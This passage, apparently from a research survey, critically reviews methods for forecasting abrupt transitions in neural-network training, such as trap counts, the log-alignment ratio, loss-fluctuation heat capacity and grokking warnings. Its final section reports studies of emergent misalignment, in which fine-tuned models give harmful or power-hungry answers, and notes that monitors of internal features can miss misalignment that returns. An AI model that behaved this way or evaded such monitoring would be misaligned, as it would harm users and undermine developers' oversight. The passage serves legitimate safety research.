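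So a few traps may come first, but the first two layers had none at the representative good checkpoint. This suggests the early traps were in the output layer or appeared only near the end of the good phase. The output layer has ten non-zero eigenvalues, too few to compare reliably with a law for large matrices.

The earlier versions of the work do not resolve the question. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025), one table lists a trap in each of the first two layers at peak accuracy without weight decay, while the 2026 versions list none. The 2025 version also treats a fall in the exponent α below 2 as an early warning. On average, α was 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 at the end of the run. But the February 2026 version places the drop below 2 just after the fall in accuracy, so it would detect that fall rather than warn of it.

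No version reports a lead time or a false-alarm rate. The networks in these experiments all lost some accuracy eventually, so there was little opportunity for a false alarm. Until someone counts traps at closely spaced checkpoints, both in runs that lose accuracy and in runs that don't, it is safest to treat them as a way of detecting trouble rather than predicting it. Trap counts could still help someone with several checkpoints and no test data avoid the worst checkpoints.

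### The log-alignment ratio

Overfitting may also show up in the way a layer responds to its inputs. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, study the unembedding matrix of a language model, which converts its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. For a matrix W with n inputs and a batch of input vectors X, the log-alignment ratio (LAR) is

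LAR = logₙ [ size of WX / (size of W × size of X) ]

where "size" means the root mean square of the entries. If the inputs are unrelated to the weights, each output is a sum of n terms that partly cancel, so it grows only as √n and the LAR is ½. If all the inputs lie along the only direction to which W responds, nothing cancels and the LAR is 1.

The ratio also has an expression in terms of the spectrum. Let pᵢ be the share of the squared singular values of W that belongs to direction i, and qᵢ the share of the squared length of the inputs that lies in that direction. Then

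LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …)

Suppose the matrix responds equally strongly in k directions and not at all in the others, and that all the inputs lie in those k directions. Each pᵢ is then 1/k and the qᵢ add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is 1/k. Rearranging gives an effective dimension of

k = n^(2(1 − LAR))

With 128 inputs and an LAR of 0.7, the network in effect uses 128^0.6, or about 18, directions. At 0.6 it uses about 49.

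Shehper and Vaswani checked this formula on small transformers trained on 12 algorithmic tasks. The networks grokked on 8 of them. They compared the formula's result with the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the inputs to the unembedding matrix. The two typically differed by about 3 directions at the final checkpoints of networks that had grokked. They differed by about 25 when the networks had only memorised their data, because the inputs were still spread over many directions. Networks that grokked finished with an LAR above 0.65, and the others at or below it.

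### The runs with 3 billion parameters

The larger experiment used language models with 3 billion parameters. Shehper and Vaswani trained each model on about 2 billion tokens, drawn from a dataset of between 200 million and 100 billion tokens. Training therefore repeated the smallest dataset about ten times and used only a fiftieth of the largest. They trained five models with Adam and five with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes the update to a weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. Two of the Adam models and three of the Muon models overfitted.

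In every run the LAR rose from about 0.5 to a peak within the first 1,300 steps and then declined. For the largest dataset the decline was slow and almost stopped. In the runs that overfitted, it became steeper as the minimum of validation loss approached. With Adam, the ratio fell by these amounts per 1,000 steps:

| Training steps | 100 billion tokens | 800 million | 400 million (overfits) | 200 million (overfits) |
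|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 3,001–4,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 0.0035 | 0.0076 |
| 5,001–6,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 | 0.0116 |
| 7,001–8,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 0.0096 |
| 9,001 to end | 0.0003 | 0.0016 | 0.0033 | 0.0065 |

Shehper and Vaswani suggest that the model trained on 800 million tokens was on its way to overfitting, because its LAR was still falling noticeably when the run ended. The run was too short to show whether this was a correct warning or a false alarm.

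Most of the signal lies in the product p₁q₁ for the strongest direction of the unembedding matrix, not in the weights alone. With Adam, p₁ grew in every run, whether or not the model overfitted, and only q₁ fell, so a tool that measures just the weights would have missed the fall. Two common summaries of the weight spectrum did worse. The stable rank, which equals 1/p₁, did not separate the overfitted models from the others, and the effective rank separated them clearly only with Muon.

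### Does the method need a baseline run?

Shehper and Vaswani propose two ways to use the ratio. One is to subtract a run's LAR from that of a healthy baseline, in their case the run on 100 billion tokens. The difference rose and fell much like the gap between validation and training loss. But the baseline must have the same architecture and optimiser. In models that shared one matrix between input and output, for example, the LAR peaked at about 0.56, compared with 0.68 or 0.69 in the main experiments. Training a second run as the baseline doubles the cost, and a developer with enough fresh text for a healthy baseline would have little reason to train on the small dataset.

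The other is to watch for a steeper decline within a single run. This needs no baseline during the run, but somebody has to decide how steep is too steep. A limit of 0.003 per 1,000 steps would have separated the Adam runs correctly, raising the alarm between steps 2,001 and 3,000 for the smallest dataset and in the next 1,000 steps for the second smallest. With Muon, the same limit would have raised a false alarm, because the LAR of the healthy baseline fell by as much as 0.0036. A limit of 0.0055 would have worked for Muon, but only narrowly. Both limits were chosen after seeing the results, and a developer would have to calibrate such a limit on earlier runs.

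Shehper and Vaswani leave a warning rule of this kind for future work and report no lead time. The steeper decline begins before validation loss reaches its minimum, so the LAR is closer to an early warning than correlation traps are. However, it has not yet passed a test on runs that weren't used to set the limit.

The LAR's main advantage is that it takes almost no compute and needs no held-out text. A developer who has such text would save little, though, because measuring loss on 2.6 million held-out tokens every 1,000 steps, as in some of the additional runs, would add roughly 0.4% to the compute. The LAR would be more valuable if it gave a reliable warning well before validation loss turned upwards, because held-out loss cannot do that by itself.

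### Where the noise threshold stops being useful

Trap counting depends on a clear boundary between signal and noise, and theory supports such a boundary for a single weight matrix. SGD starts from a random matrix and gradually strengthens the signal in it until isolated eigenvalues separate from the noise in a BBP transition. In a solvable linear model where a student network learns from a teacher, the step size and the variance of the initial weights determine whether training succeeds. Simulations of nonlinear networks show similar transitions. This theory explains how a learned signal becomes visible, but it does not predict when a network will lose what it has learned.

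The boundary becomes much less useful if one analyses the course of training as a whole. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, puts the changes to all p weights over W successive intervals into a matrix with W rows and p columns. If each entry contains noise of size ν, Xu's threshold for a detectable signal is

threshold = ν × (p(W − 1))^(1/4)

Xu applied it, with W = 10, to two small language models with about 163 million weights. Every singular value was at least 8 times the threshold in one model and at least 23 times in the other, with median ratios of 53 and 56. Xu concludes that the threshold is irrelevant here, because all ten directions in each window are signal.

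The first half of this conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. The threshold applies to the strength of a signal before noise is added, whereas the measured singular values include noise. By Xu's formulas, a matrix of pure noise would have singular values of about ν√p, which for these models is about 65 times the threshold and higher than any of the reported ratios. We therefore can't tell whether a direction contains signal by checking whether its measured singular value exceeds the threshold.

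Researchers can still apply the noise law to individual layers. Xu notes that the threshold can matter for small layers, much longer windows or very noisy training. The Marchenko-Pastur law works well for a matrix with proportions like 784 by 200, but not for one with 10 rows and 163 million columns.

Xu proposes watching the gaps between the largest singular values instead. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the gap between the squares of the second and third largest values shrank about 40-fold on average between early training and grokking. In Xu's wider set of experiments, all 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with 1 of 24 without it. A developer already knows whether a run uses weight decay, so this comparison doesn't show that watching the gap would add any warning. A fairer test would compare runs with the same weight decay, some of which grok and some of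 which don't.

The timing also varies between tasks and matrices. In networks learning to match brackets, Xu found that the ratio of the two largest singular values of a layer's weights was only 1.09 to 1.19 at grokking. It rose above 1,700 afterwards, too late to serve as a warning. In one of the language models, the gap in the updates followed the validation loss most closely after a delay of about five windows, or roughly 600 steps, so a developer watching the loss would have seen the change first.

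## Do fluctuations in the loss give warning of an abrupt transition?

A developer can also look for warnings without examining the weights, by tracking how the loss on a fixed set of examples fluctuates. Some physical and ecological systems fluctuate more as they approach an abrupt change. Whether a neural network does so depends on the kind of transition.

### Critical slowing down

Consider a single weight at the bottom of a valley in the loss. If the valley has curvature k, gradient flow removes a displacement x in a time of about 1/k, just as a direction with eigenvalue s in linear regression takes about 1/s to learn. Meanwhile the noise of SGD keeps pushing the weight away from the bottom. If the noise has strength T, the variance of x settles at T/k, and the correlation between two values one unit of time apart is exp(−k). With T = 0.01, this gives:

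| Curvature k | Recovery time | Variance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

As the valley flattens, the weight recovers more slowly and fluctuates more widely, which is called critical slowing down. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) reports that researchers have used rising variance and correlation as early warnings of climate tipping points, epileptic seizures and shifts in ecosystems.

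These signs are harder to interpret in a training run because the strength of the noise is proportional to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during the run. If the valley flattens tenfold while the learning rate falls tenfold, the variance does not change. The correlation between successive steps rises, but it would also rise if the learning rate fell and the valley did not flatten.

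### Which transitions give warning?

In a second-order transition the order parameter changes continuously, and in a first-order transition it jumps. A simple loss curve for the second-order case is

loss = ax²/2 + x⁴/4

where a falls slowly during the run. While a is positive, the only minimum is at x = 0, and its curvature is a. The valley is completely flat when a reaches zero, and then two new minima move gradually away from the centre. The recovery time 1/a grows without limit before the transition, so there is plenty of warning.

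For the first-order case, take a curve with two valleys:

loss = x²(1 − x)² − h(3x² − 2x³)

The valley at x = 0 has a loss of zero and the one at x = 1 has a loss of −h. When h rises above zero, the valley at x = 1 becomes the lower one, but the curvature at x = 0 is 2 − 6h, which is still about 2. A weight at x = 0 therefore recovers from disturbances about as quickly as before, and its fluctuations give no sign that a lower valley exists. The weight stays there until noise carries it over the ridge. If the noise is very weak, the weight may still be there as h approaches 1/3, where the old valley flattens and disappears, and critical slowing down gives a warning only then.

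### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, apply this idea to whole networks. They record the loss on each of n fixed probe examples at regular intervals, then compute the covariance matrix of these losses over a sliding window. They call it the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, after a similar object in quantum chemistry. The only step that takes substantial compute is running the model on the probe examples.

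Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this matrix:

spectral heat capacity = variance of the eigenvalues

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

The participation ratio is roughly the number of independent ways in which the losses fluctuate. If 100 losses each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, every eigenvalue is 1, so the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 100. If they all rise and fall together, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are 0, which gives a heat capacity of 99 and a participation ratio of 1. In general,

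heat capacity = m² × (n / participation ratio − 1)

where m is the average variance of a loss. The heat capacity can therefore rise because the fluctuations grow or because they become more coordinated.

Even unrelated losses give a heat capacity above zero, because the window is finite. With 200 independent recordings of 100 such losses, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives a value of 0.5. An alarm would have to allow for this baseline, which rises as the window gets shorter.

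Hennick and Corlouer prove that the heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions through critical slowing down. Hennick's blog post on the work, *Early Warning Signals For Capabilities During Training*, says that first-order transitions generally give no such warning, but describes an exception in deep linear networks, where the weights first turn towards a useful direction and then grow along it. The losses begin to fluctuate together during the turn, before they fall much. If the heat capacity rises before the participation ratio, one direction may be leading the change, while the reverse order may mean that several directions are softening at once. The leading eigenvectors show which probe examples are involved.

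They tested the method on deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. In each setting they located a transition they already knew how to produce, then checked where the heat capacity spiked. The post describes the spikes as reliable early signals that needed almost no tuning. The results show that spikes accompany known transitions, but without lead times or a false-alarm rate, a developer who sees a spike can't judge from them how much to worry.

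The losses also cannot reveal a coming change in behaviour unless at least one probe example involves that behaviour. Hennick acknowledges this and notes that a small random sample is enough for simple tasks but not for large models. A developer would need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Does gradual learning raise the same alarm?

A reader of the post objected that the method seems to measure whether losses start moving together, which could also happen when a model learns a skill gradually. The definition supports this objection. Suppose 100 losses fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each also falls steadily by 0.35 over a window of 200 recordings. The fall only doubles the variance of each loss, but because all the losses fall together, the added variance goes into a single eigenvalue, and the heat capacity rises about 200-fold without any transition.

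Subtracting the trend from each loss first would prevent this false alarm, but it would help less if learning sped up and slowed down within the window. Learning can also be gradual at one level and abrupt at another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually, while their combined effect on the model was a sharp transition. A fair test of the heat capacity would therefore include runs in which the skill develops slowly, and would fix the rule for raising an alarm beforehand.

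Such tests can overturn impressive results. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the spectral indicator that later failed had at first given 34,200 steps of warning before grokking. On fresh runs it raised false alarms, and within individual runs it largely responded to the experimenters' interventions in training.

### Warnings of grokking

Four recent methods look for signs of grokking before test accuracy rises. They differ in what they measure:

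- The commutator defect is the measure from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* of how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. It divides the distance between the two results by the product of the step sizes. On a loss surface without curvature, the order makes no difference.
- The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR), proposed by Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, divides the average squared distance between the centres of different classes by the average squared spread within a class. It uses the network's internal representation of held-out examples. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.
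- Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance of the internal representation is spread over its directions, from 0 for a single direction to 1 for all equally. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that networks grokked after it fell below about 0.61.
- The method in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* is the closest to Hennick and Corlouer's. It records the probability that the network gives to the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples and fits a simple linear model to the changes over a short window. An alarm follows when the model fits badly twice in a row.

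| Signal | Task | Warned before grokking | Lead time in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect | translating commands (SCAN) | 11 of 12 runs | 800 to 112,000 | no rate reported |
| Commutator defect | depth of nested brackets | 15 of 15 | 200 to 65,000 | no rate reported |
| ILDR | modular multiplication | 8 of 8 | 500 to 1,300 | no rate reported |
| Spectral entropy | modular arithmetic | 10 of 10 | 1,020 on average | also falls in some networks that never grok |
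| Badly fitting linear model | modular addition | 4 of 5 | median 1,068 | 6 of 12 runs |

The long lead times of the commutator defect are less useful than they look. On SCAN, two runs with the same learning rate had a spike at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fits the lead time on SCAN with a power law,

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

which has an R² of 0.99. But the lead time is just the grokking time minus the time of the spike, and in slow runs the spike comes so early that the two are nearly equal. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the law gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the spike before the start of training. The law also requires the grokking time, which is what the developer wants to know.

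False alarms are likely too. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise in the defect and a value above 20, but in earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok. Xu's interventions are better evidence that the defect is related to grokking. Suppressing the updates associated with the defect delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Amplifying the defect sped up grokking by about 50% on the bracket task but had no effect on modular arithmetic.

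Golwala's measure predicted the transition better than a simple guess, a comparison mostly missing for the other measures. The eight runs grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, so guessing the average would give a typical error of about 470 steps. Adding the average lead time of 950 steps to the alarm gives a typical error of about 250. Both methods use averages from the same eight runs they are tested on, which makes them look more accurate than they are. The lead time was longer on harder tasks, reaching 14,800 steps in a single run on combining permutations of five objects. It disappeared when the network trained on half of all possible examples, and with 40% the alarm came 500 steps late.

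A developer also cannot use an ILDR alarm to predict when learning will be complete. In five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%.

Truong and colleagues also forecast how long remains before grokking from how far the entropy still has to fall. Their forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% interval of ±6,000 steps. The entropy threshold differs between tasks, and was 0.655 for permutations. Multilayer perceptrons reached low entropy without ever grokking, so an alarm calibrated on transformers would give false alarms for them.

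The linear-model method has a measured false-alarm rate, but its threshold is hard to choose. A more sensitive setting caught all 5 transitions but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12 other runs. A stricter one gave 3 false alarms but caught only 2 transitions. On a second set of random seeds, the original rule raised almost no alarms and caught no transitions. The method does seem to detect fragile periods of training. When the linear model fitted badly, a small random change to the weights altered the network's later course about three times as much as at other times. This resembles the stronger response to disturbances in critical slowing down, but it does not establish that grokking is a second-order transition.

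### A warning that passed blind tests

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that nearly all evidence for early warnings is retrospective. Researchers identify a signal in a finished run, then look for it in earlier checkpoints. The main exception so far uses a specific internal mechanism instead of fluctuations in the loss.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Between steps 5,650 and 7,400, they learned to continue repeated passages. Before a model can form induction heads, it needs an attention head that attends to the previous token. This head appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability did. After calibration on half of the runs, an interval 300 steps wide contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 15 others. The best threshold on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only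 50 steps of warning.

With the rule fixed in advance, the intervals were also correct in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new artificial language. There were no false alarms in six runs that could not learn the ability. Changing the learning rate or batch size could more than double the gap, but the alarm still came about 84% of the way to the transition.

When the experimenters chose a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs that could not learn to continue repeated passages. Also requiring early signs of the ability removed these false alarms and gave a median lead time of 1,900 steps. A developer can therefore get a reliable warning for at least one ability in small models, but only by knowing which mechanism develops before that ability and testing the alarm on runs where the ability never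 develops.

### Grokking as escape from a trap

If grokking is a first-order transition, its timing may depend on chance. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* that the network stays in a metastable state, a valley that is not the best one, until SGD noise carries it over a barrier.

The experiment used a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. The researchers first trained it with strong weight decay, which made it drop the weaker feature. They then reduced the weight decay to a level at which a randomly initialised network learned both features in about 10 epochs. The network that had dropped a feature took about 5,500 epochs, then learned it abruptly. Networks that started with neither feature took more than 10,000 epochs and learned them one at a time. In a version with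 only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs before it dropped, as in grokking.

The theory of escape over a barrier gives the average waiting time τ as

ln τ = ln τ₀ + c × B/η

where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate, c increases with the height of the barrier, and τ₀ is the time the change would take if the barrier added no delay. Larger batches average out more of the noise and smaller learning rates weaken its effect, so both make escape rarer.

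Ersoy and Wiesner measured the wait at five learning rates, with 50 random seeds for each, and found that ln τ was close to a straight line in B/η (R² = 0.991). This is weaker support than it seems, because even without a barrier the wait would be proportional to 1/η, as smaller steps take longer to cover the same distance. That relationship would give an R² of 0.91 on the same five learning rates. They also kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test how the wait depends on it.

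The reported weight decay is also hard to reconcile with the trap. By their formula, learning the weaker feature lowers the loss only when the weight decay is below about 0.295, but they report using 0.32. At that value, the trapped state should have had the lower loss.

### What does doubling the batch size do?

Under the escape law, doubling B doubles the second term, so the new wait is τ²/τ₀. For a network that waits 5,500 epochs with batches of 64, the result depends heavily on τ₀:

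| τ₀ in epochs | Wait with batches of 64 | Wait with batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,500 | 3,025,000 |
| 500 | 5,500 | 60,500 |
| 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,050 |

Doubling the batch size also halves the number of steps per epoch, which would roughly double the values in the last column. Doubling the learning rate as well would leave the barrier term unchanged.

Ten epochs, the time the untrapped network took, is too low a value for τ₀. Ersoy and Wiesner measured the 5,500-epoch delay at a learning rate of 0.08 and tested the law at rates of 0.005 and below. With τ₀ = 10, the law would predict a wait of about 10⁴⁵ epochs at 0.005, far too long to have been observed. The barrier must therefore have contributed much less to the delay at 0.08 than is assumed in the first row. A developer who wanted to use the law would have to measure waits at several batch sizes as well as several learning rates,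 near the settings of the planned run.

### A date or a distribution of dates?

Even with the right constants, the law gives only the average wait before an escape. Over a high barrier, the chance of escape is the same at every moment, so the waits follow an exponential distribution. If the average is 5,500 epochs, 5% of runs escape within about 280 epochs and another 5% take longer than 16,500. A run that has not escaped after 5,500 epochs will still take another 5,500 on average. Fluctuations within the valley would not narrow this range, because they look the same shortly before an escape as they do long before it. A developer could forecast only the probability that the change will come within a given number of steps.

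If an abrupt transition is a single random escape over a barrier, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation across random seeds should equal its average. In Golwala's eight runs on modular multiplication, the standard deviation was only about a tenth of the average. Crossing a series of equally high barriers would reduce the relative spread, but it would take about 100 of them to reduce it to a tenth. The 30 transformers that learned to continue repeated passages were similarly consistent, so a single random escape is a poor explanation for either result.

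Random escape may still explain grokking elsewhere. Three of Xu's SCAN runs with the same learning rate grokked at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000, a spread that random escape could easily produce. Other physical explanations also remain open. Ersoy and Wiesner cite Rubin and colleagues, who describe grokking as a first-order transition, and Zhang and colleagues, who found no entropy barrier and proposed a slow relaxation like that of glass.

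Before trying to forecast when an abrupt transition will happen, a developer could train several small models that differ only in their random seed. If the transition happens at nearly the same step in each model, the average of those steps is already a useful forecast, and an early warning has to improve on it. If the steps differ several-fold, the developer should plan for a range of times and keep checking for the transition throughout the run.

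## Do safety-relevant behaviours shift abruptly, and can these methods foresee it?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, became interested in double descent soon after it was named. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) was more interested in what follows the peak in test error than in the peak itself. Beyond the interpolation threshold, a small network and a large one both fit every training example, so the data cannot explain why the large one predicts better. The difference must come from the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

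Hubinger takes this to be roughly a preference for simplicity. The worry is that such a preference could favour mesa-optimisers, models that have learned to search for ways to reach a goal, which may not be the developer's. This could happen because a general search procedure is a compact way to handle many situations. On this reading of double descent, the bias towards simplicity still matters in very large networks.

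In the comments on the post, samsamoa pointed out that early stopping removes the effect. Hubinger accepted this, but thought double descent still showed why larger models do better. Rohin Shah agreed that the effect is real in some situations but doubted that it is typical. Shah also expected powerful systems to have far more data than they can fit, in which case the region beyond the threshold would hardly matter to them. John Maxwell objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or short to describe, and that SGD may favour smooth functions without favouring optimisers.

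Shah's expectation fits pretraining, where a model such as Llama 3 is trained on about a thousand times more information than it can memorise, but not fine-tuning, where a large model may learn from only a few thousand examples.

### The case for studying transitions

Sudden change is a separate reason for concern. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023) to study how a network's internal structure forms during training, one phase transition at a time. They hoped this would show developers when to inspect a model and, ideally, let them stop a run before dangerous capabilities or values form. John Wentworth argued in a comment that they had undersold the idea, because safety work most needs to detect the transitions. Observers can extrapolate the slow changes in behaviour between transitions, but extrapolation fails at the transitions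 themselves.

Hoogland and colleagues listed ways the programme could fail. Most of the important structures might form gradually, or transitions might be so common that nobody could sort through them. A transition might also involve most of the network, which would leave researchers with as much to interpret as before.

There is also a mathematical gap between their theory, singular learning theory, and actual training. The theory describes how the most probable solutions can change suddenly as data accumulate, while a training run follows a single path through the weights. They conjectured that most transitions seen in training are of the kind the theory describes. In a later review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy called the relation between the two kinds of transition a missing piece. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the agenda, said that the theory's measure of complexity seemed to change before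 training or test performance did, but he did not know whether it changed early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied example of an unwanted shift is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful data from one narrow subject makes it behave badly far outside that subject. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then sometimes gave harmful or power-hungry answers to unrelated questions.

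*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey. It also finds that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. This supports Hubinger's broader point that it matters which solutions training favours in large models, though the finding does not involve double descent.

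Only some models show the effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, nearly all of them twice. They also fine-tuned the same models on secure code for comparison, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They scored 720 sentence completions per model and counted a run as misaligned if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were misaligned in both runs, and three others were misaligned in one. They also reproduced the original result in GPT-4o.

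The choice of training data matters at least as much as size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned on the same test, partly because such advice is close to what the test measures.

### When does it appear?

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues reported a transition within a short period of fine-tuning. They trained a rank-1 adapter, a matrix that is the product of two vectors and is added to the model's frozen weights. During the transition, these vectors turned sharply towards a new direction. The gradient norm, which measures how steep the loss is, peaked at around the same time.

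Spectral methods can miss this kind of rotation. A rank-1 matrix has a single non-zero singular value, equal to the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the vectors turn without changing length, the adapter's spectrum stays the same.

Arnold and Lörch studied behaviour directly in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They compared the answers a model gives before and after each point in a training run, and looked for the point where the two sets differ most. Their order parameters are plain-English questions about an answer, such as whether it is aligned with human values or how verbose it is, and a second language model answers them. They then calculated how much of the total change each order parameter captures. If every answer changes recognisably in style but only one in ten becomes harmful, alignment captures only a small part of the change.

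They found that behaviour changed later than the peak in the gradient norm suggested. The peak could therefore serve as an early warning, if it appeared reliably before harmful changes and not before harmless ones. Their own method can only detect a change after it happens, because it needs the model's answers from before and after the change.

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the timing with progress on the task itself. They tested checkpoints throughout each 40-step run and found the last one at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one:

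| Model | Run | Last safe step | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 12 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was twice as late in one run as in another that differed only in random seed, so a developer could not have used one run to predict when to stop the other.

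These figures probably make early stopping look somewhat better than it is. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and a larger test would have found some of the shifts earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein also searched backwards from the end of each run for the latest checkpoint that passed, which a developer can do only after finishing the whole run.

With medical data, misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39% of the task on average, and stopping training early never avoided it while preserving 90% of the task learning. Even with code, other behaviours changed at different times from misalignment. Answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, became less truthful in 13 runs, while results on the alignment test worsened in 7. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, the TruthfulQA answers became less truthful before the model had learned any of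 the task.

### Does one bad behaviour announce another?

If bad behaviours appear in a fixed order, an early, mild one could warn of a later, worse one. *Emergent Misalignment*, a workshop study by Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model every two training steps as it learned from flawed medical or mathematical answers. A language model scored Qwen's answers for hallucination (invented facts) and malice. With medical data, hallucination rose almost at once and malice followed, with a reported lead time of 18 to 22 checkpoints.

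That lead time is hard to reconcile with their other results. Eighteen checkpoints are 36 steps, but hallucination started to rise at step 2 and malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, a gap of only about 12 to 14 steps. By step 20, the malice score had already reached 31 or 47 out of 100, depending on how flawed the data were.

A larger problem is that hallucination scores passed 60 in the mathematics runs while malice stayed near zero, so using hallucination as a warning of malice would have raised a false alarm. The alarm would correctly have stayed off with clean data. But it seems to respond to flawed training data in general, so a developer would still not know whether malice was coming.

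Misalignment can also return after a developer has suppressed it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified a few internal features that control misaligned answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then penalised any fine-tuning step that strengthened them. This reduced misalignment by 93% across six kinds of harmful data but made answers slightly less coherent. Misalignment returned with longer fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers, so a monitor tracking only the original features might have missed it.

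### How solid is the evidence for a transition?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transition that Turner and colleagues described. They fine-tuned the same kind of 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. They used both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters.

The model did become misaligned, but the internal signals were unclear. The gradient norm had no distinct peak apart from one near step 200, which they considered spurious. They also measured how sharply the rank-1 adapter's path turned. If v(t) is one of its vectors at step t, the measure is

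turning = cosine of the angle between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t)

The measure equals −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it doubles back. It jumped near step 200 in the first phase, but misalignment showed no matching change. In later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse.

The comparison is imperfect because the jump occurred in the rank-1 adapter, while the misalignment scores came from the rank-32 runs. Behaviour was also tested only every 25 steps, with 50 answers to each of eight questions, which is too coarse to time a short transition. The results still show that a developer cannot count on a recognisable peak, even in a set-up close to the original one.

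Rao and colleagues' finding about answer length is more damaging. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and a second round of risky advice failed to misalign it again. But they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model, so its apparent immunity had come from a superficial property of the data. An experimenter who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model had entered a new, stable phase.

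### Can a harsh measure create a jump?

An older objection, made in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), is that many sudden gains in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look abrupt. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts only if every one is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8 answers correctly about 1% of the time. At 0.9 it answers correctly 12% of the time, and at 0.99, 82%.

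Tests of misalignment often have the same weakness. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if a judge gives it less than 30 points out of 100 for alignment. As an illustration, suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 and that their average falls at a constant rate:

| Average alignment score | Answers counted as misaligned |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% |
| 75 | 0.1% |
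| 60 | 2.3% |
| 45 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |

A developer who plotted only the right-hand column would see little change for a long time and then a sudden rise. The left-hand column would have shown the trouble much earlier, so if the objection is correct, developers have a better chance of getting a warning.

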